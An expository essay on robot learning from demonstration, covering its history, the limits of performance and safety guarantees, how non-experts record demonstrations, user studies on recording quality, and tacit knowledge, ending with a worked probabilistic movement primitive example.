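# Learning from Demonstration: How Non-Experts Program Agents by Showing, and Why Imitation Lacks Guarantees

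## What learning from demonstration is and what a guarantee would say

Learning from demonstration is a way of programming a robot or a software agent by performing the task for it. A machine records the performance, and an algorithm turns one or more of these recordings (the demonstrations) into behaviour that the agent can reproduce, preferably even when objects are in slightly different positions than they were during the recording. Researchers use "imitation learning" and "programming by demonstration" to mean much the same thing. Calinon (2019), in *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)*, gives the aim as making programming accessible to novice users. The factory workers he has in mind know the job and are "non-expert" only in that they lack training in robotics, machine learning or programming.

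Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues (2020), in *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, recommend learning from demonstration for behaviour that people can show but can't easily script or express as a quantity to maximise. Their example is driving, which is straightforward to demonstrate, although a formula that scores every aspect of good driving is very hard to write. However, a demonstrator can't point to a line of code that makes an arm stop when its gripper is empty, as a programmer can, so anyone who wants assurance that the arm will stop has to get it some other way.

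### Coding a task and showing it

To program a robot arm to put a mug in a box, a programmer first writes code that takes the mug's position from a camera and converts it from the camera's coordinates to the arm's. Next the programmer chooses where on the mug the fingers close and how hard they squeeze. The arm must then lift the mug before moving it sideways, approach the box from above, descend until the wrist sensor registers a certain upward force, and let go. The mug may lie on its side or slip, or the box may already be full, and the program needs a test and a response for each of these exceptions.

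Lozano-Perez (1983), in *Robot Programming*, gave a similar list for two arms assembling a pump. It included comparing the opening of the fingers with the expected width of the part and signalling an error if they disagreed. He reported that checks on whether a grasp or an insertion had worked made up most of the statements in many robot programs. Writing such programs took skill both in programming and in designing movements that respond to sensors, which put the languages of the time beyond the typical worker on the factory floor. Motion-planning software has since freed the user from dictating every movement. But as Ravichandar and colleagues note, the user still has to supply goal locations and intermediate points, and supply them again when the surroundings change.

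A demonstrator moves the robot's arm by hand, or with a controller, to put a mug in a box. She never states a gripping force or a safe height because, after years of handling mugs, she judges both by feel. The robot's sensors record joint angles and forces, often with camera images. The recording includes a recovery from a slip only if the mug slips and she catches it. Otherwise, the robot's response to a slipping mug will depend on how the learning algorithm extrapolates from the recording.

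### Terms and symbols

A small vocabulary covers most of the theory.

- The **state**, *s*, is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next, including the weight of the mug.
- The **observation**, *o*, is the part of the state that reaches the sensors. A camera image does not show the weight.
- An **action**, *a*, is what the agent does next, such as moving the gripper one centimetre to the left.
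- A **policy**, *π*, is a rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action. It is the thing that the algorithm learns.
- A **rollout**, *τ*, is one run of the policy from start to finish.
- The **horizon**, *T*, is the number of decisions in a rollout. An arm that chooses ten actions a second and needs 20 seconds for the mug has a horizon of 200.
- The **reward**, *r*, is a number attached to a situation or an action, for example 1 at the moment the mug comes to rest in the box and 0 at every other step.

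Adding up the rewards of a rollout gives its score, and averaging that score over many rollouts gives a single figure for the policy:

*J*(*π*) = average of (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T)

Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2020), in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, describe robot manipulation tasks in nearly this form, which mathematicians call a Markov decision process. They sum rewards forever instead of stopping at a horizon, and multiply a reward that arrives *i* steps ahead by *γ* to the power *i*, where *γ* is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. They also split the reward into a goal specific to the task minus a penalty common to all tasks, so a robot could earn its point for the mug and lose a little for wasted effort.

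They concede in a footnote that a model in which the agent sees only observations describes most robot learning problems more accurately, but researchers seldom use such models because they are so hard to solve. This matters for the proofs that follow, because much of the theory is about policies that act on the state *s*, while a real robot usually acts on the observation *o*.

Theorists usually call the demonstrator "the expert" and write *π*_E for the demonstrator's policy. The expert is whoever the algorithm copies, even a novice who has never touched a robot. However, Ravichandar and colleagues observe that methods commonly treat the demonstrations as optimal, a habit carried over from supervised learning, where good results depend on correct labels. Calinon likewise finds that most algorithms assume expert data. That assumption can easily fail when the demonstrations come from novices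 or crowdsourced recordings. If the demonstrator is a novice, a theorem that a robot will do nearly as well as "the expert" means only that it will do nearly as well as that novice.

### From magnetic tape to ALVINN

Teaching robots by showing is almost as old as the industrial robot. General Motors installed the first one, a Unimate, in 1961 to tend a die-casting machine. Five years later, Trallfa, a small Norwegian maker of farm equipment, could not find enough people to paint its wheelbarrows. According to *Success story* (Marshall and Bredin, 2008), a history published by the robot manufacturer ABB, the engineer Ole Molaug built a painting robot that was programmed by recording a skilled painter's spray patterns on magnetic tape. Trallfa sold its first machine outside the company in 1969, for enamelling bathtubs and shower trays.

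In 1983 Lozano-Perez described this family of methods, which he called guiding, as the earliest and most widespread way of programming robots. The worker moved the arm to each position in turn, and the machine stored the joint coordinates. The program was that list plus signals to close the gripper or start the welding gun, and it did not require a general-purpose computer. The program had no loops, conditions or calculations, so the arm went through the same motions whether or not a part was there. That was good enough for spot welding, painting and simple materials handling, where engineers could arrange for every part to arrive in the same place, but not for assembly and inspection.

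Research in the 1980s tried to do more than replay a recorded demonstration. *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) describes how early systems split a recording into subgoals and turned these into if-then rules over relations such as "in contact" or "close-to". An engineer still had to set the distance that counted as "close-to". Later systems used statistics to find what stayed the same across several demonstrations of a task, assuming that the constant parts were the essential ones.

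Programming by demonstration also developed in office software. Between 1980 and 1984, Daniel Halbert built SmallStar, a simulation of the Xerox Star office system that users could program by demonstration. He explains in *SmallStar* that he wanted to let users program the systems they used. In *Eager*, Cypher gives the example of someone who must paste a weekly meeting into a calendar Monday after Monday. Computers ought to excel at such chores, but most users cannot hand them over because they do not know how to program. Both accounts appeared in *Watch What I Do*, a collection edited by Cypher, Halbert and colleagues (1993).

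The best-known early neural network that learned from a person is ALVINN, which steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. However, the version Pomerleau presented in *ALVINN* in 1988 learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each labeled with the correct steering direction, and Pomerleau still only hoped to train it on a human driver. After half an hour of training, it followed roads about as well as a system that other groups at the university had spent many months developing.

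*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) introduced training the network on a human's driving. A person drove the van at about four miles an hour for roughly five minutes. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, passed it through five hidden units to 30 output units representing steering directions, and adjusted its connections until its output matched the driver's steering. It could then drive at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road not used in training. The driver only had to drive, whereas a conventional system would have needed a programmer to decide which features of the road mattered, write detectors for them, and work out how to steer from their output.

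Pomerleau also saw that a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, and so gives the network no examples of how to get back there. He used software to shift each camera image sideways, making 14 extra views as if the van had drifted, and corrected the steering for each. This worked on the roads he tried, where the network drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or it reached a difficult intersection. He offered no proof that it would work on other roads, so that had to be tested by experiment. The same has usually been true of neural networks that learn by imitation.

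### What a guarantee contains

A **performance guarantee** is a proved bound on how far a policy's results fall short of some standard. With the demonstrator as the standard, it has this form: if certain assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

*J*(*π*_E) − *J*(*π*) ≤ *ε*

Here *ε* is the largest shortfall the theorem allows and *δ* is the chance that the bound fails. Some theorems compare the learned policy with the best possible policy instead of the demonstrator's, which is a stricter standard whenever the demonstrator is unskilled.

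Let *F* be the set of states that must never occur, such as the gripper touching a person's face. A **safety guarantee** means that a rollout avoids *F* throughout, either always or with probability at least 1 − *δ*, again under stated assumptions.

Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. An arm that never moves can be safe around mugs but earns no reward. If a policy delivers 98 mugs out of 100, the demonstrator delivers all of them, and each mug earns one point, the policy's average shortfall is only 0.02 per rollout. The shortfall is the same even if both failures involve tipping hot coffee over somebody's hand, because the reward doesn't penalize burns.

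Every guarantee therefore includes a quantity, a probability and a set of assumptions, and a reader has to check all of them. The probability is easy to misread because it can refer to different things. If 99% is the chance that a single rollout goes well, and rollouts are independent, there is about a 63% chance that something goes wrong over 100 mugs. If 99% is instead the chance that the demonstrator recorded a representative set of examples, an unrepresentative set may produce a policy that is bad every day.

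How much a guarantee tells us depends on the quantity it covers and the assumptions it makes. Ravichandar and colleagues list performance guarantees among the strengths of the field in their survey, but these are much narrower than a bound on *J*. Several methods learn a movement as a dynamical system, a rule that assigns a velocity to every position of the hand, and constrain the rule so that all paths end at the target. The quantity is the distance to the target, which provably shrinks to zero with probability one. The assumptions include a low-level controller that can carry out the motion, and Ravichandar and colleagues warn that the arm may be unable to follow a path learned as hand positions in space. Convergence is a real achievement, and valuable for a robot working close to people, but the hand can still converge on a point inside the box by going through its side.

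Guarantees also tend to be harder to prove for more capable policies. A policy that depends on time alone, like the taped spray patterns, is comparatively easy to analyse but cannot react to anything. Policies that respond to the state are harder to prove stable. Networks that go straight from camera images to actions can take on tasks for which nobody has a compact description of the state, but Ravichandar and colleagues judged in 2020 that theoretical guarantees were very challenging to derive for them because the networks apply so many nonlinear transformations. They saw this as a barrier to safety-critical use. They do credit demonstrations with drawing robots towards safe regions, compared with learning by trial and error. That tendency is useful but has no *δ* attached, and they add that not every method can guarantee that the robot stays there.

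A high success rate in tests differs from either guarantee because it describes only the runs that were tested. A robot that put the mug away in 20 runs out of 20 may still have a policy that fails one time in ten, since such a policy gets through 20 runs without a failure about 12% of the time. Statistics can turn a test record into a bound on the failure rate, but only by adding assumptions, chiefly that future runs resemble the tested ones. That assumption may fail if the table is moved to a sunnier room.

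A bound on performance also requires a measure of performance, which demonstrations do not supply. A recording contains observations and actions but no reward *r*. If the demonstrator sets the mug down gently, in eight seconds, with the handle to the left, the goal may be the gentleness, the speed, the handle's position, or none of these. Billard and colleagues describe the need for a "metric of imitation", a set of weights for how much it matters to reproduce each component of a skill. The algorithm or its designer has to choose these weights before anyone can score an attempt. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from the demonstrations, but Ravichandar and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because several reward functions can explain the same recordings equally well. A bound on how often the policy's actions differ from the demonstrator's requires no reward, but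 it only limits copying errors. A robot that copies 199 of 200 actions correctly may still let go of the mug at the wrong moment.

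## How non-experts record demonstrations and how good the recordings are

An algorithm can learn only from what a recording contains, which depends on how the recording was made. To show a robot the mug task, a person might push the robot's arm by its wrist, drive it with a joystick, wear a sensor glove, or put the mug in the box with her own hand while a camera films her. Each method records different data and lets her feel and see different things while she works.

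### Ways to record a physical task

In kinesthetic teaching, the robot's motors cancel the arm's weight and otherwise give way, so a person can guide it by hand. Sensors in the joints log the angles, software calculates the gripper's position from them, and the person opens or closes the gripper with a button. She sees the table directly and feels through the arm when the mug touches the box, though she also feels the arm's bulk. Nobody sends the motors a command during the recording, so the log holds positions but no actions. Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²*, supply the missing actions by treating each recorded position as the arm's target one sample earlier.

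Her hands can spoil the recording by blocking the camera's view or by adding the force of her push to the sensor's reading of the mug's pressure. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) add in *How Should We Teach Robots?* that she has to watch the whole arm, because she can easily leave it in a posture that suits the current movement but hampers the next.

With teleoperation, she sends commands through a joystick, a headset with hand controllers, or a sensor that tracks her hand, so the log can contain both her commands and the robot's response. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) used a simulated version of the mug task and logged 13 numbers twenty times a second: three for the position of the robot's wrist, four for its orientation and six for its finger joints. They also logged the operator's commanded target in the same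 13 numbers, along with the view from a depth camera. The commanded position differs from the actual one when something blocks the robot's movement. If she presses the mug onto the floor of the box, the target lies below the floor while the hand stays above it, and an algorithm can infer from the gap roughly how hard she pressed.

A joystick or a hand-tracking sensor gives the operator no sense of touch. For delicate contact, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, recommends a force-feedback exoskeleton, which pushes back on the wearer, or a SpaceMouse, a knob that the operator pushes and twists. The team also used force control to make the robot itself more yielding. On tasks with constrained movement or continuous contact, operators succeeded every time with force control, compared with 80 to 87% of the time when the robot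 held its commanded position stiffly. Peak contact forces fell by 55 to 71%.

Delay causes other faults. If the video reaches the operator late, she notices an overshoot only after it has happened, waits for the picture to catch up, and moves back. The mug still ends up in the box, but the recording includes the overshoot, the pause and the correction. The team advises keeping the total delay below about 100 milliseconds.

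A sensor glove records how far each finger bends, and a separate tracker usually follows the wrist. The wearer can control a robot hand with the glove, but she can't feel what the robot touches unless the glove has force feedback. She can also pick up a mug herself and feel it through the fabric. A hand-held gripper is a copy of the robot's gripper on a handle, with a camera attached. The user moves it to the mug and squeezes a trigger to grip it, and she feels the mug's weight through the handle. The device records the camera images, how far the jaws are open and its own path through the room. No robot has to be present, so she can record in her own kitchen, but she may make movements that the robot's arm cannot follow.

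Video of people is easy to collect but records the least information. The person works at her usual speed with her full sense of touch, but the camera doesn't record forces or joint angles. Software has to estimate the pose of her hand from the pixels, including any fingers hidden behind the mug. The video also shows a human hand where the robot will later see its own. Yamaguchi and colleagues mention methods that redraw the robot in recorded images to make them resemble the images the policy will receive.

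### Matching one body to another

A human hand has more than 20 joints, and a human arm has different proportions from a robot's, so copying the person's joint angles would rarely put the gripper in the right place. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem. Ajaykumar, Hager and Huang (2023) point out in *Curricula for teaching end-users to kinesthetically program collaborative robots* that kinesthetic teaching avoids this problem because the person works directly with the robot's joints. The other methods need software to translate the person's movements into the robot's, except for simple joysticks, where the person translates in her head.

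To steer an arm, the software usually translates the position of the operator's hand and works out the robot's joints afterwards. An *absolute* mapping has the form

*p*_robot = *s* · *R* · *p*_hand + *b*

where *R* rotates the operator's coordinates into the robot's, *s* scales the movement up or down, and *b* shifts it to the right place. The same hand position always produces the same gripper position. A *relative* mapping uses only changes in position:

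Δ*p*_robot = *s* · *R* · Δ*p*_hand, while a clutch is engaged

When the demonstrator releases the clutch, she can return her hand to a comfortable position without moving the robot, as people do when they lift a computer mouse at the edge of the desk. The Maniformer team prefers absolute mapping for long continuous movements and relative mapping for small workspaces or frequent repositioning.

The software must then find joint angles that put the gripper at the target, a calculation known as inverse kinematics. There may be several solutions or none. Using computer models of 25 two-armed robots, the Maniformer team found that humanoid arms could reach 55% of a vertical slice through the shoulder, but covered only 41% of the tool orientations there. An operator who tries to tip a mug at the edge of that space has to reposition the robot's body first, and that movement becomes part of the demonstration.

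Fingers are harder. The robot hand in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study has five fingers but only six driven joints. They used an existing method that searches for finger angles *q* that reproduce the shape of the operator's hand. In simplified form, it minimises

Σ *w*ᵢ · ‖*v*ᵢ(*q*) − 1.15 · *h*ᵢ‖²

Here *h*ᵢ is the line from one point on the human hand to another, such as from the tip of the thumb to the tip of the index finger, and *v*ᵢ(*q*) is the matching line on the robot. The factor 1.15 allows for the difference in size, and the weights *w*ᵢ determine which lines matter most. The formula matches the shape of the hand, but the demonstrator cares about the mug, which may slip from the robot's hard fingertips in a pose that would hold it firmly between soft human ones.

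### Hands, joystick and gestures compared

Vanc and colleagues had eight people, aged 24 to 40, teach a robot arm by moving it by hand, with a joystick, and with gestures over a hand-tracking sensor. Five had never taught a robot by hand, and seven had never controlled one by gesture. The tasks were picking up a peg and dropping it into a bowl, touching a measuring point with a probe, and wrapping a cable around a fixture. The researchers varied the layout, for example by moving the peg or blocking the measuring point with a door, to make two versions each of the peg and cable tasks and three of the probe task. Each person demonstrated all seven versions with all three methods, for a total of 168 demonstrations.

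The robot then replayed the demonstrations, normally at least three times each. The researchers judged about 4% unsafe for the robot or the board and counted these as failures.

| Task | Guiding the arm by hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg picking | 88.0% (17 s) | 99.2% (26 s) | 92.7% (38 s) |
| Probe | 83.0% (20 s) | 80.3% (39 s) | 72.2% (42 s) |
| Cable wrapping | 58.1% (24 s) | 53.1% (65 s) | 48.8% (75 s) |

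*Share of replays that succeeded, with the approximate average length of a demonstration in brackets.*

The joystick worked best on the peg task, which mostly needed straight movements from above. The other tasks required people to turn the gripper while moving it, and with a joystick they had to move and turn it in separate steps. All the participants found it easiest to guide the arm by hand. They rated the mental demand of this method at 1.7 on a scale of 1 to 7, against 3.9 for the joystick and 3.7 for gestures, though the joystick was the least tiring physically.

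These success rates are less precise than they look. Each figure for the cable comes from 16 recordings, so one recording changes it by about six percentage points, more than the gap between hand guidance and the joystick. Replaying a recording three times adds less information than making three recordings, because a bad grasp is likely to fail each time. The differences in duration are much larger and probably more reliable.

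Replay is also a much easier test than learning. The robot repeated each recording in the same layout the participant had used, so the 88% applies only to pegs in the same positions as in the recording. A policy that has to find a peg in a new position might do far worse. Even on this easier test, around half of the cable replays failed, usually because of slipped grasps, poor alignment or unfinished movements. The participants understood the task but had trouble doing it through a robot.

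### Measuring the quality of a recording

Some recordings that succeed are still better to learn from than others, and researchers would like to know which before they train anything. Two common measures are the length of the path and its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If *x*ₜ is the position of the gripper at step *t*, and *x*ₜ‴ its third derivative,

path length = Σ ‖*x*ₜ₊₁ − *x*ₜ‖  and  jerk = average of ‖*x*ₜ‴‖

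Measuring consistency requires several recordings from the same person. Following earlier work by Sakr and colleagues, Yamaguchi and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the person's path lengths, or of the jerk in their movements, by the average. A small result means that the person does the task in much the same way each time. If they sometimes pass a box on the left and sometimes on the right, the recordings give the algorithm two different actions for the same view. *TacMind* (2026), a paper on robots that use touch, also advises operators to avoid detours, frequent stops and large variations, but to keep any movements that safety requires.

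None of these numbers reliably measures the quality of a demonstration. Sojib and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, found that path length and jerk sometimes tracked quality, but not consistently across tasks and datasets. They propose a score based on the frequencies in the movement instead. When they used it to discard the worst half of a mixed collection, policies trained on the remainder performed better than policies trained on everything.

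To test what happens to wasted motion, the Maniformer team fine-tuned an existing robot model, π0.5, on demonstrations that contained detours. The resulting policies kept about 90% of the extra path length but only 45% of the extra jerk. With detours in 80% of the data, the robot took 29% longer. Every demonstration with a detour had ended in success, so a filter that checks only for success would have kept them all.

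A smooth, direct recording can still lack something the robot needs. An operator in the room may see a mug behind a carton on the left and reach for it with the left arm, while the robot's cameras show only the carton. In the team's experiments, policies trained on such data chose the correct arm half the time, no better than chance. When operators had to search for the object through the robot's cameras during the demonstration, the policies chose correctly every time. The team also warns that the same joint reading can mean different postures on two robots if their zero points differ. A miscalibrated robot failed in all 30 trials.

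### What the operator sees

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied the operator's view. In their simulator, a life-size robot hand hides the mug at the moment of grasping, so the operator has to move the hand aside or guess. They replaced the hand on the screen with 11 small markers, or keypoints, at the fingertips and finger joints.

Eighteen novices took part in three groups of six. One group saw the ordinary hand, another saw all 11 keypoints in colour, and the third saw the same keypoints with only the five on the thumb and index finger in colour. Coloured keypoints brightened near the mug. Four experts, including the paper's first author, used the ordinary view for comparison. After at least ten minutes of practice and 20 successes, each person made 100 attempts to put the mug in the box, each lasting up to 19 seconds.

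The researchers then drew 100 successful demonstrations at a time from each group and used them to train diffusion policies, which are neural networks that produce actions by gradually removing noise. One version of the policy received the robot's joint positions and the depth camera's view of the full scene. The other received only the keypoints of the hand and two points on the mug.

| Operators and their view | Successful attempts | Full-scene policy | Keypoint policy |
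|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, ordinary hand | 320 of 600 (53.3%) | 48% | 56% |
| Novices, all keypoints coloured | 352 of 600 (58.7%) | 54% | 54% |
| Novices, thumb and index finger coloured | 441 of 600 (73.5%) | 46% | 57% |
| Experts, ordinary hand | 360 of 400 (90.0%) | 62% | 70% |

*Policy columns show the share of runs in which the policy placed the mug within 400 steps, or 20 seconds.*

Novices had over a third more successes when the thumb and index finger were coloured than with the ordinary view. Their jerk also became almost as consistent as the experts', and they reported less mental effort. The policy trained on these demonstrations was the weakest of the novice-trained policies when it observed the full scene, but the strongest when it observed the keypoints. With keypoints, its lead at 20 seconds was only one percentage point, but at 10 seconds it had placed 40% of the mugs,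 compared with 26% for the next best novice-trained policy.

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that designers should choose the operator's display and the policy's inputs together. That seems right to me, and I think the lesson is too simple to depend on these exact figures, which come from six people per group and vary widely from person to person.

The success rates of novices with the ordinary view had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, and the researchers ran no significance tests between groups. They also can't separate the benefit of an unobstructed view from that of the brightening keypoints. They ran each policy only ten times on a physical robot, which is too few to rank the full-scene versions, since these succeeded five to seven times each.

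Although the training data excluded failed demonstrations, the experts' demonstrations produced better policies than the novices' did, whichever inputs the policy had.

### What people find hard

Ajaykumar, Stiber and Huang (2021), in *Designing User-Centric Programming Aids for Kinesthetic Teaching of Collaborative Robots*, watched eight people teach an industrial arm to stack blocks, hang up a towel, pour paper clips and put a cup on a rack. Half of them had no programming experience. Most recorded continuous movements, because that took less thought than choosing separate points for the arm to pass through. But the arm was tiring to move, and one participant said that "wrestling it into that final position was harder than I thought". The recordings also picked up jerks and pauses.

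People who set separate points got smoother movements that were easier to edit. However, the robot's planner determined the path between the points, and several participants didn't anticipate this and caused collisions. When something went wrong, more people started over than fixed the faulty step.

The researchers then built Demoshop, an editor that turns a continuous recording into points about ten centimetres apart and displays them in a 3D view of the workspace. Among 16 new participants, the median time to record a first task was 183 seconds with Demoshop and 278 seconds with the manufacturer's software. Participants decided for themselves when they had finished, so the shorter times don't necessarily mean better recordings.

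People make other mistakes when demonstrating long tasks. Ajanović and colleagues asked 16 people to teach an arm to move a carton from a box to a supermarket shelf. The arm could grasp the carton in the box only from above, but couldn't put it on the shelf with that grasp, so it had to set the carton down on a table and grasp it again from the side. When people demonstrated the whole task in one go, 76% of trials contained an error, such as knocking other objects or moving the arm while the gripper was closing. When they could divide the task into steps and redo a single step, 55% of trials did.

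Ten people got better results with steps and five with one continuous demonstration, but the difference in average scores was not statistically significant. Eight preferred steps, six preferred one continuous demonstration, and two liked both. Their preferences did not match their results, so asking users which method they like may not show which one works for them.

### Practice, instruction and feedback

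Most people's demonstrations improve with repetition. At the University of Waterloo in Canada, 28 students guided the arm of Pepper, a humanoid robot, through four cleaning tasks in each of five sessions. They were alone with the robot, and nobody told them how to move the arm. On average, their demonstrations covered 78.5% of the area to be cleaned in the first session and 91% in the last. Nine students did well from the start and fifteen improved. Four did poorly throughout; they rarely used both hands and hardly ever held the robot's upper arm. An experimenter simulated Pepper's learning by choosing between pre-recorded motions, so the results apply only to the demonstrations.

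It is less clear that lessons help more than practice. Ajaykumar, Hager and Huang gave 14 students a 40-minute course on moving a robot's joints individually, gripping objects and planning ahead, while 13 others spent the time building block towers with the robot. A day later, both groups taught the robot four new tasks. The researchers found no significant difference in success, speed, smoothness or confidence. All but one of the 27 students completed every task, so there was little chance of finding a difference in success. Many of the students also came from computer science, so a course might help people who have never programmed more.

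Instruction may matter more for deciding what to demonstrate. To lay a table for any number of guests, a robot needs reusable pieces such as "pick up a fork" and "put it beside the plate". A single recording of a table laid for two is of little use for laying a table for four. In *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability* (Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), 28 people taught tasks in four settings, including packing boxes and dispensing medicine, and watched a video of an expert's solution after each setting. As they went on, they divided new tasks into more useful pieces, recorded fewer redundant ones and took less time. Everybody both practised and watched the videos, so it is unclear which helped. The participants also did not see the robot perform what they had taught.

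In a later experiment they did. Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, divided 48 people into four groups, all of whom could replay learned skills on the real arm. One group could also see the robot's planned movements through an augmented-reality headset. Another received comments from the AI model ChatGPT-4o on their plans and recordings, and another had both kinds of help. The researchers then ran the taught skills on familiar tasks, on new tasks and with objects in new places:

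| Help available | Average task completion |
|---|---|
| Replay only | 19% |
| Replay and AI comments | 31% |
| Replay and headset | 32% |
| Replay, headset and AI comments | 56% |

People with all the help also predicted the robot's performance better than people with replay only, though they spent longer teaching. This is some of the best evidence that feedback improves what a robot can do afterwards, because the researchers scored the robot as well as the recording. The result is also discouraging for replay, the standard way of checking a demonstration. The AI's comments on individual recordings did not help, partly because it misidentified objects, so the researchers dropped them from the final design, which they did not test separately. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), a driving simulator study, likewise found that automatic feedback improved people's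 demonstrations and that an agent learned new tasks better as a result.

Most participants in these studies were students and other young adults. They taught tasks that researchers had chosen, in laboratories, usually for a few hours at most. A nurse who wants a robot to fetch a patient's slippers has to choose the task, arrange the room and notice her own mistakes. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, August 2026) describes a planned study that is closer to this situation, but reports no results. The researchers intend to recruit people who care for older adults and have no background in robotics or computer science. Over three visits to a house on the Georgia Tech campus, the carers would teach a pair of robot arms household tasks, and on the last visit they would invent their own.

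### Demonstrations as shift work

Companies that train robots on a large scale mostly no longer rely on end users for demonstrations. The Maniformer team, which publishes on a website of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, draws on more than 200,000 hours of data collection covering over 20,000 tasks. By comparison, the 168 demonstrations in Vanc and colleagues' study total less than two hours.

At that scale, small savings in an operator's time matter. In one test, operators picked an item up from the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. The median time was 36 seconds when they controlled every part of the robot with hand controllers and had to switch between parts. It fell to 17 seconds when software moved the waist and a headset steered the base and head, which let operators do everything at once. Operators lasted about 62 minutes at a screen before feeling discomfort, compared with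 19 minutes in a virtual-reality headset, so the team recommends screens for long shifts at a fixed station.

The operators also stop being novices. Six who worked continuously started at 180 to 400 successful items an hour and reached 790 to 1,030 over five to seven weeks. No study of home users involves nearly that much practice. After two months, such an operator may be an expert at driving the robot and still have no training in programming.

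This changes who the "expert" in a theorem is likely to be. Calinon's factory worker knew the job but lacked technical training, while a professional operator knows the interface but may never have worked in the factory or kitchen where the robot will be used. The operator can teach it to grasp many kinds of mug without knowing which shelf a particular family keeps them on. Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues argue that collecting enough data from real homes would be expensive and could expose private information, and they want residents to supplement a robot's training with their own demonstrations. The end user would then teach only the last part of the task, to a robot that has already learned most of its skills from other people.

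## What a demonstration conveys and what it leaves out

A resident who shows a robot which shelf her mugs belong on also shows it how to hold a mug, how fast to carry it and how softly to put it down. She may never have thought about any of these. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), called such knowledge tacit: "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A demonstration can pass some of it on because she only has to do the task. But the demonstration leaves out a good deal, including her reasons and the accidents she avoided.

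### Know-how without words

Polanyi's examples are cycling and swimming. A cyclist coordinates a complicated pattern of muscle movements to stay upright, but she can't list them and may be quite wrong about how she balances. Polanyi's explanation is that she attends to the ride and merely relies on the movements that make it up. Similarly, a blindfolded person feeling her way with a stick at first notices it jerking against her hand, but with practice she feels the objects at its tip. Someone setting down a cup notices the saucer more than the pressure on her fingers.

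Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to bridge the gap that instruction leaves. In a passage reprinted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, he adds that an apprentice who copies a master picks up rules that the master does not know explicitly. But a human apprentice has hands like the master's and has handled objects since infancy. A learning algorithm lacks that experience, so it depends more heavily on what the recording measures.

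| Know-how | Data that capture it | What video alone shows |
|---|---|---|
| Grip | Finger or jaw positions | The fingers that face the camera |
| Force | Force or touch readings, or the gap between commanded and actual position | Only side effects, such as a dented carton |
| Timing | Time stamps | Timing to the nearest frame |
| Approach angle | Position and orientation of the hand | An estimate from the image |
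| Order of steps | Any recording of the whole task | The order, if nothing blocks the view |
| Habits of care | Speed, height and tilt over several recordings | Speed and height, roughly |

Force is the easiest part of a demonstration to lose. Two people can move a cup along the same path, one with a rigid arm and one with a loose arm, and a log of positions will look the same for both until the cup bumps into something. *VIDP* (Khalil, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes arm stiffness as a hidden variable in recordings that capture only movement.

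### Five demonstrations with a cup

It is easier to tell which details of a task matter from several recordings than from one, because people tend to correct deviations that threaten the result and let others pass. Researchers who study human movement call this the minimal intervention principle. *Task-dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* gives the example of steering a boat, where the person at the rudder should correct for gusts more vigorously in a narrow channel than on the open sea.

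Suppose someone places a cup on a saucer five times, with these invented measurements:

| Measurement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways distance from the saucer's centre, halfway (cm) | 2 | 9 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| The same distance at release (cm) | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Tilt of the cup, halfway (degrees) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
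| Direction of the handle at release (degrees) | 20 | 75 | 40 | 110 | 55 | 60 | 34 |

The route varies by nearly four centimetres, but the cup lands within about two millimetres of the same spot. The cup stays almost level, while its handle points in many directions. Someone who had never seen the task could guess that the cup has to land in the middle and stay upright, but that the route and the handle's direction can vary.

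Paraschos, Daniel and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Movement Primitives*, turn this idea into a model of the whole movement. They replace time with a phase *z* that runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so that a slow demonstration and a fast one line up. They then describe each path as a weighted sum of smooth, overlapping bumps:

*y*(*z*) = *w*₁ · *φ*₁(*z*) + … + *w*ₙ · *φ*ₙ(*z*) + noise

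Here *y* is a position, such as the angle of a joint, *φ*ᵢ is a bump centred on one part of the movement, and *w*ᵢ is its height. Each demonstration has its own set of weights. The model treats these sets as draws from a normal distribution with means *μ*ᵢ and covariances *C*ᵢⱼ, which give a mean path and a variance at every moment:

mean(*z*) = Σᵢ *φ*ᵢ(*z*) · *μ*ᵢ

variance(*z*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ *φ*ᵢ(*z*) · *C*ᵢⱼ · *φ*ⱼ(*z*) + *σ*²

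where *σ*² is the variance of the noise. For the cup, the result is a band around the mean path that is wide in mid-air and narrows to a few millimetres at the saucer.

The covariances also let a robot adapt the movement. If a vase now stands in the way and the cup has to pass 12 cm to the side, the model works out where the release should shift (leaving noise aside):

new release = 0.0 + (covariance of halfway and release ÷ variance halfway) × (12 − 7)

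The covariance in the table happens to be zero, because wide swings ended no further to one side than narrow ones. The robot can therefore take the wider route and still aim for the middle of the saucer.

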